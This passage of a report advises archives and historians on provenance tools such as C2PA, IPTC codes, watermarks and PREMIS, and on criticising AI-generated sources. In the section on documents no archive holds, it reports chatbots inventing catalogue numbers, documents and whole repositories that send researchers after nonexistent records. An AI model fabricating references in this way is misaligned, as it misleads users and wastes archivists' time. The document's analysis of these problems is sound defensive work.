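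Content Credentials put a signed record in the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes the standard, began in 2021 with Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic. According to C2PA's news page, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024, and TikTok followed in July 2026. Murray and Sternfeld list Google's Pixel 10 phones, Ring doorbell cameras and several Adobe products among the early adopters. Archives will therefore receive signed files even if they never sign any themselves.

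### How a signed record works

Suppose an archive scans the soldier's portrait and signs the untouched scan. The signing program builds a block of data called a manifest and usually embeds it in the image file, in these steps:

1. The program writes assertions, which are statements about the file. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds and requires two of them in every manifest: a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hard binding.
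2. For the hard binding, the program computes a hash of the file, leaving out the bytes that hold the manifest. A hash does the same job as the checksums that archives already use for fixity.
3. The program also computes a hash of each assertion and lists these hashes in a structure called the claim. If someone later changes one word of an assertion, its hash will no longer match.
4. The program signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have, and attaches a certificate. In the certificate, a body called a certificate authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to the signer. An outside service may add a time-stamp as evidence of when the signing happened.

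In simplified form, the manifest might look like this:

```
Assertions
  actions        created; source type: print
  hard binding   SHA-256 hash of the image file
  metadata       title, date, catalogue number
Claim            hashes of the three assertions
Signature        archive's signature and certificate
                 time-stamp: 5 December 2026
```

A viewer program checks all this when somebody opens the picture. It computes the hashes again and compares them with the stored ones, then uses the public key to test the signature. It also checks that the certificate was valid at the time of signing and came from an authority on a trust list. If someone has changed a single pixel, the file's hash won't match. If everything matches but the authority isn't on the list, the record is intact, though the person opening the picture has no good reason to believe the signer's name.

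The key that signs a credential often belongs to software or hardware, as C2PA's explainer describes, and the explainer leaves the identity of people to optional extensions. A credential from a news photographer's camera may therefore be good evidence of the make of camera but no evidence of who was holding it.

The standard also lists "created" assertions, which count as the signer's own statements, separately from "gathered" ones, which don't. An archive could use the two lists to keep its own findings apart from what a donor reported.

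Plain text and camera raw files can't hold a manifest, so the program has to store it in a separate file. Archivists who ask photographers for raw files should also ask for these companion files, which are easy to leave behind when copying a folder of pictures.

### Codes for how a picture was made

The source type in the example comes from IPTC's *Digital Source Type*, a list that includes these codes:

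| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `digitalCapture` | A digital camera or recorder captured it from real life |
| `computationalCapture` | A device merged several frames automatically, as many phones do |
| `negativeFilm`, `positiveFilm`, `print` | Somebody digitised it from film or paper |
| `algorithmicallyEnhanced` | An algorithm corrected it without changing the main content, for example by sharpening |
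| `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` | Somebody edited it with generative AI |
| `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | Generative AI created it |
| `compositeCapture` | A mix of elements, all captured from real life |
| `compositeSynthetic` | A mix in which at least one element is generative AI |
| `composite` | A mix in which any element may or may not be generative AI |

The untouched scan of the soldier is coded `print`. The restored copy is harder to classify. Sharpening normally counts as `algorithmicallyEnhanced`, but here the software changed the content by turning a smudge into a regimental badge. The operator may not have noticed the change, so an archive would be safer choosing the code by the kind of software used, with the generative code for any work done by a generative model.

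The code `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` covers AI edits as different as filling a scratch in a photograph's sky and replacing a face, so a short written description is still necessary.

IPTC also changes the list. It retired `softwareImage` in 2022, and `minorHumanEdits` and `digitalArt` in 2024. An archive that updates old codes should also keep the originals, since a replacement may not mean quite the same thing.

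*TCR4CAP* (2026), a draft for libraries, archives and museums from the US Federal Agencies Digital Guidelines Initiative (FADGI), proposes a simpler division into AI-assisted, AI-modified and AI-generated material. "AI-assisted" covers only uses that do not change the meaningful content, such as colour balancing or transcription. Amazon's category of the same name is much broader and includes a book whose author had AI refine the text.

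Anyone can add or change an IPTC code in a file's ordinary metadata. Putting the code in a signed manifest makes later changes detectable and ties the code to a signer, but doesn't ensure that the code is correct.

### Finding a credential after someone has removed it

Social media platforms often discard the manifest when they resize an upload, and a screenshot never has one. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository, where people can look it up using the picture alone.

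One way to retrieve a picture's manifest is through an invisible watermark, an identifier that a program hides in the picture by making changes too small for people to notice. Software can later extract the identifier and use it to retrieve the manifest from a repository. The other way is through a fingerprint, a short summary that a program computes from the picture's appearance. Resizing a picture changes an ordinary hash completely but should change a fingerprint very little. Fingerprints can also match pictures that are merely similar, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result.

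A forger could copy a watermark from a real photograph into a fake. C2PA's implementation guidance suggests also storing a fingerprint in the manifest, so that software can compare it with the picture carrying the watermark. The guidance also describes a case in which a man takes a woman's old video of civil unrest, replaces her credentials with his own, and presents it as recent. A news producer searches a shared repository by fingerprint and finds the woman's manifest, which has an earlier time-stamp. An archive that had kept her manifest could expose the same deception decades later.

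Fingerprints suit archives better than watermarks because they don't alter the pixels. An archive should watermark only the copies it gives out, if at all. Both methods depend on a repository that someone keeps running. C2PA doesn't operate a central one, and if a company closes its repository, the identifier can no longer be used to find the provenance record.

Researchers also use watermarks to mark a picture or text as AI-generated without linking it to a manifest. Murray and Sternfeld call the results promising but not yet trustworthy enough for libraries and archives.

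### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires AI companies to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them as artificially generated or manipulated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights*, an article from the law firm Marks & Clerk, gives the beginning of August 2026 as the start date for the Act's new transparency rules. The European Commission had proposed extra time for systems already on the market, so some pictures generated later in 2026 may lawfully have no mark.

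The article doesn't prescribe Content Credentials or any other technique, so a company can choose signed metadata, a watermark or some combination. It also doesn't require an archive to mark AI material that it only holds, or to go back through older collections.

The law should still mean that more generated files carry a mark when they reach an archive. The archive's own routine processing can remove that mark, for example if a program deletes unfamiliar metadata from every image. Staff should check for marks before converting any file and record what they find. This is especially important for watermarks, because reading one may require a tool that its maker later withdraws.

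### What happens over fifty years

Converting a file breaks its credential even if the picture looks exactly the same. Suppose the archive moves 40,000 scans from TIFF to a newer format in 2040. The bytes of every file change, so none of the old hashes match. The archive can sign a new manifest for each converted file and cite the old file as an ingredient, C2PA's term for something that went into the current one. The restored portrait would need the same treatment:

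```
Assertions
  actions        opened the scan
                 edited it with [name of program]
                 source type: compositeWithTrained-
                 AlgorithmicMedia
  ingredient     parentOf: the untouched scan
                 old manifest; result of checking it
  hard binding   hash of the restored file
Claim            hashes of these assertions
Signature        archive's signature, certificate, time-stamp
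```

A reader can follow this chain back from the restored copy to the scan. The chain includes the scan's manifest but normally not the scan itself, so the reader can't recompute the scan's hash and has to rely on the archive's signed statement that the old credential was valid when staff made the new file. Anyone who wants to repeat the check needs the scan, which is one more reason for the archive to keep it.

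If staff only add information, such as a corrected date, they can sign an update manifest without hashing the picture again. C2PA advises against removing old manifests but accepts that a publisher might want to replace details of how a picture was taken and edited with its own publishing information. An archive may therefore receive a validly signed news photograph whose earlier history the publisher has deliberately removed.

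A manifest without a time-stamp becomes invalid when its signing certificate expires. With a trusted time-stamp, a viewer can still confirm years later that the certificate was valid at signing. Someone can add a time-stamp after signing, but only before the certificate expires, and that deadline is easy to miss.

A photographer might cover a war with a signing camera that has no internet connection and so can't reach a time-stamping service. If the camera's certificate expires in March 2027 and the photographer's family donates the files in 2050, the archive can still compare the pictures with their hashes, but the signature will no longer pass the standard check. Private papers often arrive decades after their creation, so archivists should raise this with photographers long before a donation. C2PA also recommends storing evidence that nobody had revoked the certificate, since the certificate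 authority's online service may not exist later.

Trust lists change too. C2PA introduced its official list with version 2.0 of the standard in January 2024, and a programme open to the public has since replaced the coalition's internal list. A viewer in 2050 may use a list that no longer includes an authority listed in 2026. The archive should save a dated copy of the relevant list at ingest, along with the full result of its own check.

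The format is also changing quickly. By August 2026 the standard had reached version 2.4, the fourth version in two years. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification for version 2.2, allows a viewer to support only one version. If the viewer encounters an outdated element it doesn't support, it may ignore it or treat the whole manifest as having unknown provenance. When American and partner security agencies published the U.S. Department of Defense's *Content Credentials* guidance in January 2025, they expected the standard to become ISO 22144 soon. An ISO standard would give archives a stable text to consult, but they would still need software that can read the older versions.

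Today's signature methods may also become breakable. C2PA plans to add methods designed to resist quantum computers once common software libraries support them. An archive can presumably protect existing signatures by continuing to add new time-stamps to old manifests before the old methods fail. But if nobody maintains a collection for twenty years, its signatures may not be renewed in time.

### Recording the same history in PREMIS

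Archives had a way to record changes to digital files long before Content Credentials. PREMIS is an international standard for preservation metadata that grew out of a working group in 2003–2005. It describes digital objects, the events that happen to them, and the people or programs responsible. Much of what goes in a signed manifest also fits in PREMIS, as the draft comparison from FADGI shows:

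| Information | PREMIS | Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | `eventType`, `eventDetail` | `action`, `description` |
| When | `eventDateTime` | `dateTime` |
| AI program | `linkingAgentIdentifier` | `softwareAgent` |
| How AI was involved | `eventDetail` | `digitalSourceType` |
| Human check | Role "human reviewer", plus the outcome | `description`, possibly an AI disclosure |
| Earlier file | Linked source object | Ingredient and its manifest |
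| Whether the file has changed | Fixity | Hard binding and signed claim |

For the soldier's portrait, a PREMIS event could link the original scan to the sharpened version and record which program sharpened it, when, and that an archivist compared the two. If the archivist later noticed the invented badge, staff could record the error in another event without changing either file.

PREMIS needs no certificate or outside trust list, and FADGI suggests building on it where an institution doesn't need digital signatures. But the PREMIS record stays in the repository, so it helps the archive's staff but not a museum that finds the file online.

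An archive that records provenance in both its database and the signed file will eventually find that the two disagree, for example because someone corrected a date only in the database. The Federal Agencies Digital Guidelines Initiative (FADGI) advises deciding in advance which version is authoritative. The database record seems the better choice because staff can correct it in one place, whereas nobody can recall every signed copy.

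FADGI's draft, published for comment on 26 August 2026, describes four levels of progress: planning what to record, building it into workflows, requiring standard formats, and testing that the system works. Even the top level doesn't require outside verification. One suggested test, simple enough for almost any archive, is to alter a test file on purpose and check whether the system detects the change.

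### What libraries have tried

The Library of Congress has done more to organise discussion of Content Credentials than to apply them. In January 2025 it started a group for government bodies, libraries, archives and museums. Potter and colleagues published the group's 14 "user stories", which are questions about how the standard could help at each stage from creation to access. The questions include what to do when an incoming file already has credentials, how to link an access copy to its original, and how to show that a redacted record is authentic.

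*C2PA for G+LAM* (Murray and Potter, 2025) adds two practical ideas from the early drafts: issuing certified copies with less paperwork, and using historical maps as evidence in land claims. Certified copies are probably the best use for archives, because the archive is the right body to confirm that a copy matches what it holds, which is all the recipient needs. A signature on a map would help similarly, but it couldn't show that the surveyor had put the boundary in the right place.

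The group's white paper, which Murray and Sternfeld wrote in February 2026, treats Content Credentials as an extension of existing archival practice. It suggests that a repository could sign statements that a file is an access copy, that AI processing followed a documented policy, or that staff checked the file's integrity. It calls for research, collaboration, pressure on vendors and open sharing of results, including failures. Murray and Sternfeld deliberately don't recommend particular tools, so an administrator looking for a procedure will get more from the FADGI draft.

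A reader of Potter and colleagues' post warned the group not to promise more than C2PA could deliver, because attackers can alter the metadata and forge watermarks. The reader said simpler and more robust methods existed. The Library replied that Content Credentials were one option among several.

Northwestern University's library has more detailed plans, but by December 2025 it had not begun testing signatures. The *2025 Content Credentials Progress Report* (Zellner, Sluzenski and Warner, 2025) describes consultations, mock-ups and a list of fields for digitised items: host institution, terms of use, title, date, original format, creator, location in the collection, and an ARK. An ARK is a permanent identifier that leads to the item's page in the library's digital collections, so somebody who found a photograph elsewhere could use its ARK to reach the full catalogue record.

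The ARK may be the most useful field, because it would still work after the certificate expired, provided the library maintained it. A forger could attach the same ARK to another picture, but a reader who followed it would see the real one.

Northwestern's staff also ran into practical problems. The library's image server delivers pictures separately from the stored files, which makes it harder to keep the provenance with the pictures. Staff hoped to use an S/MIME certificate, a type mostly used to sign email, but nobody at the university had ever generated one. Northwestern can get these certificates free through an existing agreement, and Zellner and colleagues note that C2PA accepts them. However, since version 2.2 the coalition has reserved its own trust list for certificates issued specifically for signing claims. An S/MIME certificate might therefore produce a valid signature from a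 signer that most viewers don't recognise.

The library is continuing despite worries that the standard is too closely tied to Adobe and suits news, advertising and commerce better than cultural heritage. It reasons that the infrastructure exists and enough others are using it. This choice is sensible for a large university library, though it depends on the industry staying interested.

Starling Lab, a partnership between Stanford University and the USC Shoah Foundation, combines Content Credentials with decentralised storage. Murray and Sternfeld explain that its first aim is to preserve the foundation's 56,000 testimonies from Holocaust survivors. For new material, the lab's method records the time, location and device at capture, then stores an encrypted file across a network and registers it on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter unnoticed. This gives strong evidence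 about a new recording from the moment of capture. For an interview recorded in the 1990s, the method can show only that nobody has changed the file since registration, so the archive has to rely on its older custody records for the years before that.

ARCHANGEL, the British trial described earlier, addressed the conversion problem more directly by computing signatures from a video's content instead of the file's bytes. Its 256-minute limit came from the size of the blocks on the Ethereum blockchain, so archives could avoid it by using the signatures without the blockchain. However, a list of signatures kept by one archive would be easier to tamper with than a shared one.

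### What a signature can and can't show

A validly signed statement can still be wrong. Someone could generate a picture of the flooded railway station, display it on a good monitor and photograph the screen with a signing camera. The camera might well label the result `digitalCapture`, and every check would pass. FADGI also warns about stolen keys, which let a thief sign anything in the owner's name until the authority revokes the certificate.

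An archive takes on some responsibility when it signs other people's files. According to C2PA's explainer, if someone crops a picture in a program that doesn't support credentials, whoever signs the picture next implicitly vouches for the crop. An archive that signs a donated photograph could therefore seem to endorse edits it knows nothing about. The archive should state in the manifest that it is signing the file as received and hasn't verified the earlier history.

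The absence of a credential proves nothing. Most existing photographs predate the standard, and honest people remove credentials every day by posting pictures online. A missing credential might be slight evidence that a picture is not AI-generated, because generators now have to mark their output. Suppose 20% of the pictures reaching an archive are generated, and that 40% of generated pictures and 5% of camera photographs arrive with their credentials intact. About 14% of the pictures without credentials would then be generated. That figure would be a poor guide to any picture that somebody had a motive to fake, because the faker would remove the credential.

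### Risks to the people named

Provenance can endanger the people who make a record. A credential may include the time, place and device, and the C2PA standard helps this information travel with the picture. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a July 2026 report from a human rights organisation that works with video, examines how these systems could increase surveillance of journalists, human rights defenders and filmmakers.

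*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes a photographer who documents abuses and wants to show an affiliation with a news agency without giving a name. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer either, because a government could force it to disclose what it knows. Paquin explores methods ranging from pseudonyms to full anonymity. An archive that receives such pictures would have to accept a gap in the chain of custody, and it should record why the gap exists instead of trying to fill it.

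C2PA lets a later signer redact an assertion, as long as the new manifest records the redaction. An archive could keep the full credential with its restricted master and publish a copy without the location or name. It has to check the whole chain of manifests, because an older one cited as an ingredient may contain the same details. It should also check whether a public repository holds a copy of the original manifest, which anyone could retrieve with a fingerprint of the published picture. C2PA recommends that repositories let creators remove entries or limit who can search them, but each operator sets its own policy.

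Murray and Sternfeld add that details that seem harmless today may become dangerous when laws change or someone combines records from many collections. Archives close some paper files for decades for similar reasons, but they can't close provenance they have already published inside thousands of files.

### What a small archive can do

For a small archive, staffing is a bigger obstacle to using C2PA than licence fees. C2PA's explainer says that organisations of any size can use the standard because it is open and royalty-free, but the archive still needs someone to obtain certificates, protect the private key, follow changes to the standard and renew time-stamps. If Northwestern has to work out how to generate a certificate, a county archive with two staff will probably depend on a vendor. Murray and Sternfeld warn that an archive in that position may lose control over how it verifies and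 moves its own records.

A small archive can get much of the benefit without signing anything. It can keep each incoming file as it arrived, run a free credentials viewer on it, and save the result with the date and the viewer's version. It can record later changes in PREMIS or a well-kept spreadsheet, and print a catalogue number and a note about AI in the margin of any copy it publishes. It should give priority to checking incoming credentials promptly, because it can start signing its own copies later but can't add a time-stamp to a donor's photograph once the certificate has expired.

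## What do these choices mean for historians?

A valid digital signature can show a historian who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Before relying on a source, historians also ask who made it, when, for whom, and how it survived, a practice called source criticism. Generated material makes all four questions harder to answer, and what a historian can find out in 2050 will depend heavily on what collections keep and record now.

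### Who made it, when, for whom, and how did it survive?

In March 2024, somebody published *Maximize Your Twitter Presence* under the name Shu Chen Hou. Its advice on getting a verified account includes the phrase "As of my last update in September 2021". 404 Media, which found the book in Google Books that April, pointed out that Elon Musk had bought Twitter in 2022 and changed verification completely. A historian who trusted the publication date would think the old rules were still in force in 2024. The book has two dates, the date when the language model's information ended and the date when the book went on sale. An archived web page also has a third, the date when a crawler saved it.

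The name on the cover isn't much help either. If a model wrote the text, the wording is weak evidence of the opinions of whoever published it. The choice of subject is better evidence, as is the number of other books under the same name (dozens, mostly for children). As for the audience, a content farm's page has to rank well in a search engine before people see it, so its odd headings and repeated phrases may be there to improve its ranking.

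In *Representing Biases, Inequalities and Silences in National Web Archives*, Hegarty (2022) warns against assuming that somebody thought an archived website worth keeping, even though survival used to suggest this. A staff member at the National Library of Australia told Hegarty that large crawls stop "when we hit a target, or when we run out of money", so a page may be in the archive because the crawler followed a link to it before the crawl stopped.

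A historian of Twitter should probably ignore the Twitter book and others like it, but a historian of online work might want hundreds of them. The book shows what a self-publisher thought would sell in 2024, and that neither the publisher nor the shop caught a mistake any Twitter user would have noticed.

Historians disagree a little about how much AI has changed source criticism. Finn, quoted by the University of Luxembourg, thinks traditional source criticism is "quite challenged" by AI content, and Clavert expects that in 20 years it will be hard to tell which parts of today's sources were made by humans. *Understanding AI as a Historical Source* (2024), a teaching exercise by the Critical AI Literacy Team, has historians evaluate AI output as critically as any other source. These positions are compatible, since historians can still ask the same questions about a source even if the answers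 become harder to find.

### Photographs of events that never happened

Peter Kraus, a retired obstetrician in Queensland, escaped the Nazi death camps as a child. In 2026, a Facebook page posted a vintage-looking photograph that it presented as Kraus aged eight, with an account of his deportation to Auschwitz. The boy in the picture isn't Kraus, who wore glasses at that age. In *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, Kraus told Summers that the story was "made up, but not totally". He said he was not born in Czechoslovakia or in 1936, as the post claimed, and never reached Auschwitz because a bombed bridge diverted the train.

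Such posts are dangerous to a historian because they mix true details with false ones. The name and the emigration to Australia are real, so a quick check would seem to confirm the story. Kraus could correct it because he is alive and had published a memoir. Olga Horak, another survivor in the posts, died in 2024, so her grandson had to reject the picture on her behalf. In two generations, nobody will be able to correct such posts from memory.

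German memorials and archives protested against AI-generated Holocaust content in an open letter on 13 January 2026 (Stiftung Hamburger Gedenkstätten und Lernorte, *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms*, 2026). They wrote that content farms want clicks and advertising money, while other accounts want to dilute the facts or swap the roles of victims and perpetrators. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation that runs the Buchenwald memorial, gave the news agency AFP the example of pictures of "well-fed prisoners", meant to suggest that the camps weren't so bad (CBS News, 2026). A historian usually can't tell the motive from the picture, and needs to know the account's name, what else it posted and whether it earned money.

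For *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* (2026), Benjamin Possin collected 100 fake concentration-camp posts on Facebook between early June and early August 2026, mainly about the Neuengamme camp near Hamburg. The most common stories were hopeful ones about liberation and solidarity, and 99% of the accounts addressed English speakers. Facebook had labelled 34% of the posts as AI-generated, and only 16% of the videos. The sample is small and not random, so these percentages shouldn't be generalised to all of Facebook. The posts are worthless as sources on 1945, but they are rather good sources on what people in 2026 expected an English-speaking audience to click on. Summers found that most of the accounts behind the posts about Australian survivors were based in Pakistan, which is useful to anyone studying the trade in such posts.

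Future historians may not have the posts. Facebook is largely closed to crawlers, as Hegarty explains, so national web archives will hold few of them. The memorials also want platforms to remove AI content that breaks a labelling rule. Removal would protect readers now but destroy the evidence unless somebody copied it first. Possin's project began as internal documentation, and the Dachau memorial illustrated the letter with a screenshot of one post, "The Blanket of Strangers", which it saved on 26 August 2025. Before reporting a fake, a memorial should save the whole post, including the account name, the comments and any label.

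Fakes can also make people doubt real events and documents. In November 2026, an AI-generated picture showed a masked activist spraying "Free Palestine" on a statue of Anne Frank in Amsterdam. The picture is fake, but Summers reports in *Anne Frank statue graffiti image is an AI-generated fake* that activists have vandalised an Anne Frank statue there several times. Somebody who learns only that the picture is fake might conclude that no such vandalism happened.

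The founders of the Global Authentic Memory Initiative (GAMI), a non-profit started by students in Munich, think the greater danger is that genuine records will be dismissed. As LMU's *Fighting Deepfakes* (2026) explains, GAMI puts a time-stamped hash of each digitised file on the Bitcoin blockchain and has the archive sign it, so the file never leaves the archive. In October, the German government and Google's charitable arm together promised GAMI €400,000. Tachles' *Gegen Holocaustfälschungen* reports pilots at Dachau and Flossenbürg.

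GAMI's time-stamp will be strong evidence that a file existed in 2026. Rosa Bauer, one of GAMI's founders, hopes it will show that the file predates fakes that are indistinguishable from genuine recordings. That argument gets weaker every month, and a sceptic in 2060 could reply that generators were already convincing in 2026. The negative, the other frames on the same roll and the record of who kept them are better evidence that a photograph from 1945 is genuine.

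### Is this just forgery again?

Historians have exposed forgeries for centuries. In 1440, Lorenzo Valla showed that the Donation of Constantine, supposedly a fourth-century imperial decree, was written in the Latin of a later period. In 1983, laboratories exposed the "Hitler diaries" partly by finding post-war materials in the paper and binding. People exposed the Kraus photograph in a similar way, by comparing it with a witness's account, a memoir and a genuine family picture.

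Some of the old methods for detecting forgeries are weaker now, because a digital file has no paper to test and a model can imitate the vocabulary of 1944 better than most forgers could. Tracing an item's custody and comparing it with other sources still work, but they take time. The historian Cameron Blevins argues in *Generative AI and History in 2025* that the real difficulty with AI history videos is their number, since most of them wouldn't fool anyone. Iris Groschek, who works at the Hamburg memorials, said some sites were posting Holocaust fakes once a minute, according to CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day* (2026). That rate amounts to 1,440 pictures a day, and nobody can investigate that many as carefully as the Hitler diaries were investigated. Historians therefore have to start with items that have a known history, and treat a picture without one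 as unusable until somebody finds where it came from.

Documentary makers face the same choice with less time and a fixed budget. The Archival Producers Alliance, an association of people who find and license old footage for documentaries, published guidelines on generative AI in 2024. It advises filmmakers to put primary sources first, tell viewers when material is synthetic, and keep a cue sheet of the generated material, much as productions already do for music. The cue sheet may be the most useful part for historians, because a generated street scene can look like found footage once somebody clips it from the film, and the clip may not include the on-screen label. An archive that takes in a documentary should ask for the cue sheet at the same time, since production companies often close soon after a film is finished.

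University teachers give similar advice. The University of Amsterdam's *Prompting the Past* (2025), produced by a class, concludes that future historians need solid training in both "traditional" source criticism and using AI.

### Documents that no archive holds

AI can also mislead historians without adding anything to a collection. In December 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose archives cover prisoners and victims of war, warned that chatbots were inventing catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and whole platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* mentions the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository, neither of which exists.

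The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Only some of those contain invented citations, and the library hasn't said how many. Each request for an invented document takes a lot of work to answer, though. Sarah Falls, who heads the library's work with researchers, told Vergano that "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist" than to deal with a made-up publication.

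A published book should appear in some library catalogue, so an empty search of several large ones is nearly conclusive evidence that it doesn't exist. A letter is harder to rule out because there is only one copy. It might be in a box described only as "Correspondence, 1943–44", have had a different number before a reorganisation, or be in another archive. An archivist can look for signs that the reference is invented, such as a format the institution has never used or a box number higher than the last in the series. If the reference looks plausible, someone may have to search the box for the letter.

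The ICRC's *AI-generated archival references* also tells researchers that a reference nobody can find doesn't mean the organisation is withholding information. This warning matters because a researcher who trusts the chatbot and is told that the file doesn't exist may suspect a cover-up, especially when the subject is a massacre. The notice's claim that chatbots "cannot indicate that no information exists" is too strong. They sometimes do say so, but users can't easily tell when a confident answer is invented.

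The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to check their sources and disclose any that came from AI, and will probably limit the time staff spend on verification. Both seem reasonable, but a time limit might lead staff to give up on a genuine reference that is garbled, perhaps one copied from a grandfather's notebook. Staff should therefore ask where a reference came from before deciding how long to search.

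Invented references can become harder to expose with time. If a student's essay cites a nonexistent file from the International Committee of the Red Cross and a web crawler saves the essay, a later researcher can find an archived page that mentions the file. Two such pages look like independent confirmation, even if both writers got the reference from the same chatbot. Historians can guard against this by tracing every citation back to someone who has seen the document.

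### Counting words after 2022

Many historians and linguists count words across millions of texts, too many to check individually. Google's Ngram Viewer charts how often phrases appear in scanned books from 1500 onwards. When 404 Media searched Google Books for "As of my last knowledge update" in 2024, it found dozens of books, and most of those in the first eight pages of results appeared to be AI-generated. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute predicted that the Ngram Viewer would "probably be completely unusable in a few years".

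AI-generated books have not so far affected Google's Ngram data for older periods. Google said that none of the books 404 Media flagged had affected Ngram results, though it didn't promise to filter such books out later. *The Deontic Gap* (2026), which compares words of obligation in AI, human and historical text, uses Ngram data for 1920 to 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period, so the series is nearly free of its output, but extending it to later years would risk including more.

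Historians who use Google's Ngram Viewer can guard against some later changes by naming the version of the dataset they used. Google updates its current datasets but keeps the 2009, 2012 and 2019 versions under permanent identifiers, so others can repeat a count made with the 2019 version. The links below each chart search all the books now in Google Books, which may include generated books that aren't counted in the chart. Google also leaves out phrases that occur in fewer than 40 books. This removes phrases peculiar to one author, but does little to keep out generated text when one name can appear on dozens of titles.

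Even a correct count of books can misrepresent what people read. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) found that books with more than 25% of their text attributed to AI by a detector made up 20% of the sample but only 12.1% of sales. The Ngram Viewer doesn't weight books by sales, so an unread book counts as much as a bestseller of the same length. This was always true, but it matters more when a book costs almost nothing to produce.

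Another resource, Robyn Speer's wordfreq, is no longer updated. It estimated word frequencies in more than 40 languages from sources such as news, books and social media, according to Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’*. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer explains that the data stop in 2021 and doubts that anyone has reliable information about how humans have used language since. Stopping was sensible for a tool whose users expect word frequencies from human writing. Historians of the 2020s can't ignore material from after 2021, so they have to try to separate human from synthetic material.

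A rise in a word's frequency isn't enough to identify AI writing. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) looked for words that had become more common in scientific abstracts and tested whether ChatGPT overuses them. The researchers had ChatGPT summarise 10,000 human abstracts and write a new abstract from each summary, then compared the resulting 9,953 pairs. "Mash" had become ten times as common in the published abstracts, but ChatGPT isn't known to overuse it, so something else must explain its rise.

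Words that mark text as AI-written also go out of date. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in abstracts after March and April 2024, around the time researchers publicly linked them to AI. Writers may have started deleting them, or the models may have changed. A historian who counted "delve" to estimate AI use would wrongly conclude that AI use peaked that spring.

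### A false trend in a web archive

Suppose a historian wants to know whether people wrote more about local life after the pandemic, and counts "sense of community" in a national web archive from 2020 to 2026. Human writers use the phrase 20 times per million words throughout. AI text uses it 80 times per million, and makes up a quarter of the archived words in 2026, close to the higher of the estimates for whole-web crawls. The 2026 rate is then:

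0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 35 per million

The chart shows a 75% rise, and the historian writes an article about a revival of neighbourliness that never took place.

Counting each page only in the year the archive first captured it can make the problem worse. An annual crawl saves the same page repeatedly, so counting every capture mixes old text into each new year. Without those repeats, the AI share of the 2026 text might be 35%, which would push the rate to 41 per million. First captures are still the better choice because they show when text entered the archive, and the historian can correct the rate afterwards. A capture date also proves that a page existed by that day. The date printed on a page is weaker evidence, since anyone can publish a generated article in 2026 and date it 2019.

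A domain filter also helps when the mix of archived sites changes. The archive may have had more money for crawling in 2024 and reached thousands of small business sites for the first time, which would change the mixture of writers even without AI. The historian could count only sites that the archive captured every year since 2020, or only government sites. If the AI share on those sites is 6%, the false rise shrinks to 18%. But officials' prose is poor evidence of how neighbours felt, so the historian would be answering a less interesting question, though more reliably.

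Dropping every page that a detector flags still leaves some AI text in the count. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity misses a fifth of the AI text, so the phrase still appears to rise by about 19%.

A better method keeps both groups and corrects for the errors. In 100 million words from 2026, the detector flags 21.5 million, and 1,630 of the 3,500 uses of the phrase are in flagged text. The Rogan–Gladen formula, described earlier for estimating a library's AI share, works here on the words and then again on the phrase:

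AI share of words = (0.215 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 25%

AI share of uses = (1,630/3,500 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 57%

That leaves 75 million human words and 1,500 human uses, or 20 per million, exactly as in 2020.

| Method | 2020 | 2026 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | 20 | 35 | +75% |
| Count only first captures | 20 | 41 | +105% |
| Count only government sites | 20 | 23.6 | +18% |
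| Remove flagged pages | 20 | 23.8 | +19% |
| Correct for detector errors | 20 | 20 | None |

The correction may fail on real data because it assumes that the detector is as accurate on pages with the phrase as on other pages. A detector might well treat a favourite AI phrase as a sign of AI. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the human uses instead of 2%, the corrected rate would be about 18 per million, and the historian would report a decline that never happened. The historian could check for this by running the detector on pages that contain the phrase and entered the archive before ChatGPT. The historian should also generate text with several models from different years (the "delve" researchers used one) to check whether AI overuses the phrase.

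If a rise remains after all this, AI could still have caused some of it, because people pick up phrases from what they read. That part is a real change in human language and belongs in the article.

### What each policy leaves behind

Excluding AI material from a collection gives historians a cleaner record of human writing but misleads them about what people read. Wagner links the trivialising of the Holocaust to the attitudes of some young visitors to the camps. A historian studying that link in 2050 would need the fake pictures more than another set of genuine ones.

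Exclusion can also create misleading trends. If the web archive in the example had kept everything until 2025, when 20% of its text was AI-generated, and then started deleting flagged pages, the phrase "sense of community" would seem to fall from 32 per million to about 24 in a year. A historian could work out why from a dated notice of the policy change, but not from the pages. The same is true of losses the archive didn't choose, such as newspapers that block its crawlers.

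Admitting everything without labels creates more problems for historians who read individual pages than for those who count words across the full text. Those who count can run the better detectors of 2050, but a family historian who finds the false story of Peter Kraus on a saved page has no such help. Better detectors also can't replace a publisher's answer about which tools it used, and by 2050 the publisher may have closed. Libraries and archives with little staff time should therefore spend it on asking people which tools they used and saving the answers, and leave most detector runs until a researcher needs one.

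Labels can mislead later readers who take them for facts. If a historian had 100 genuine camp photographs and the 100 fakes that Possin collected, and removed everything the platform had labelled, the remaining 166 pictures would include 66 fakes, or about 40%, but the set would look checked. A missing label can mean that somebody examined the item and found nothing, or that nobody examined it. Collections should therefore record every check, including those that found nothing.

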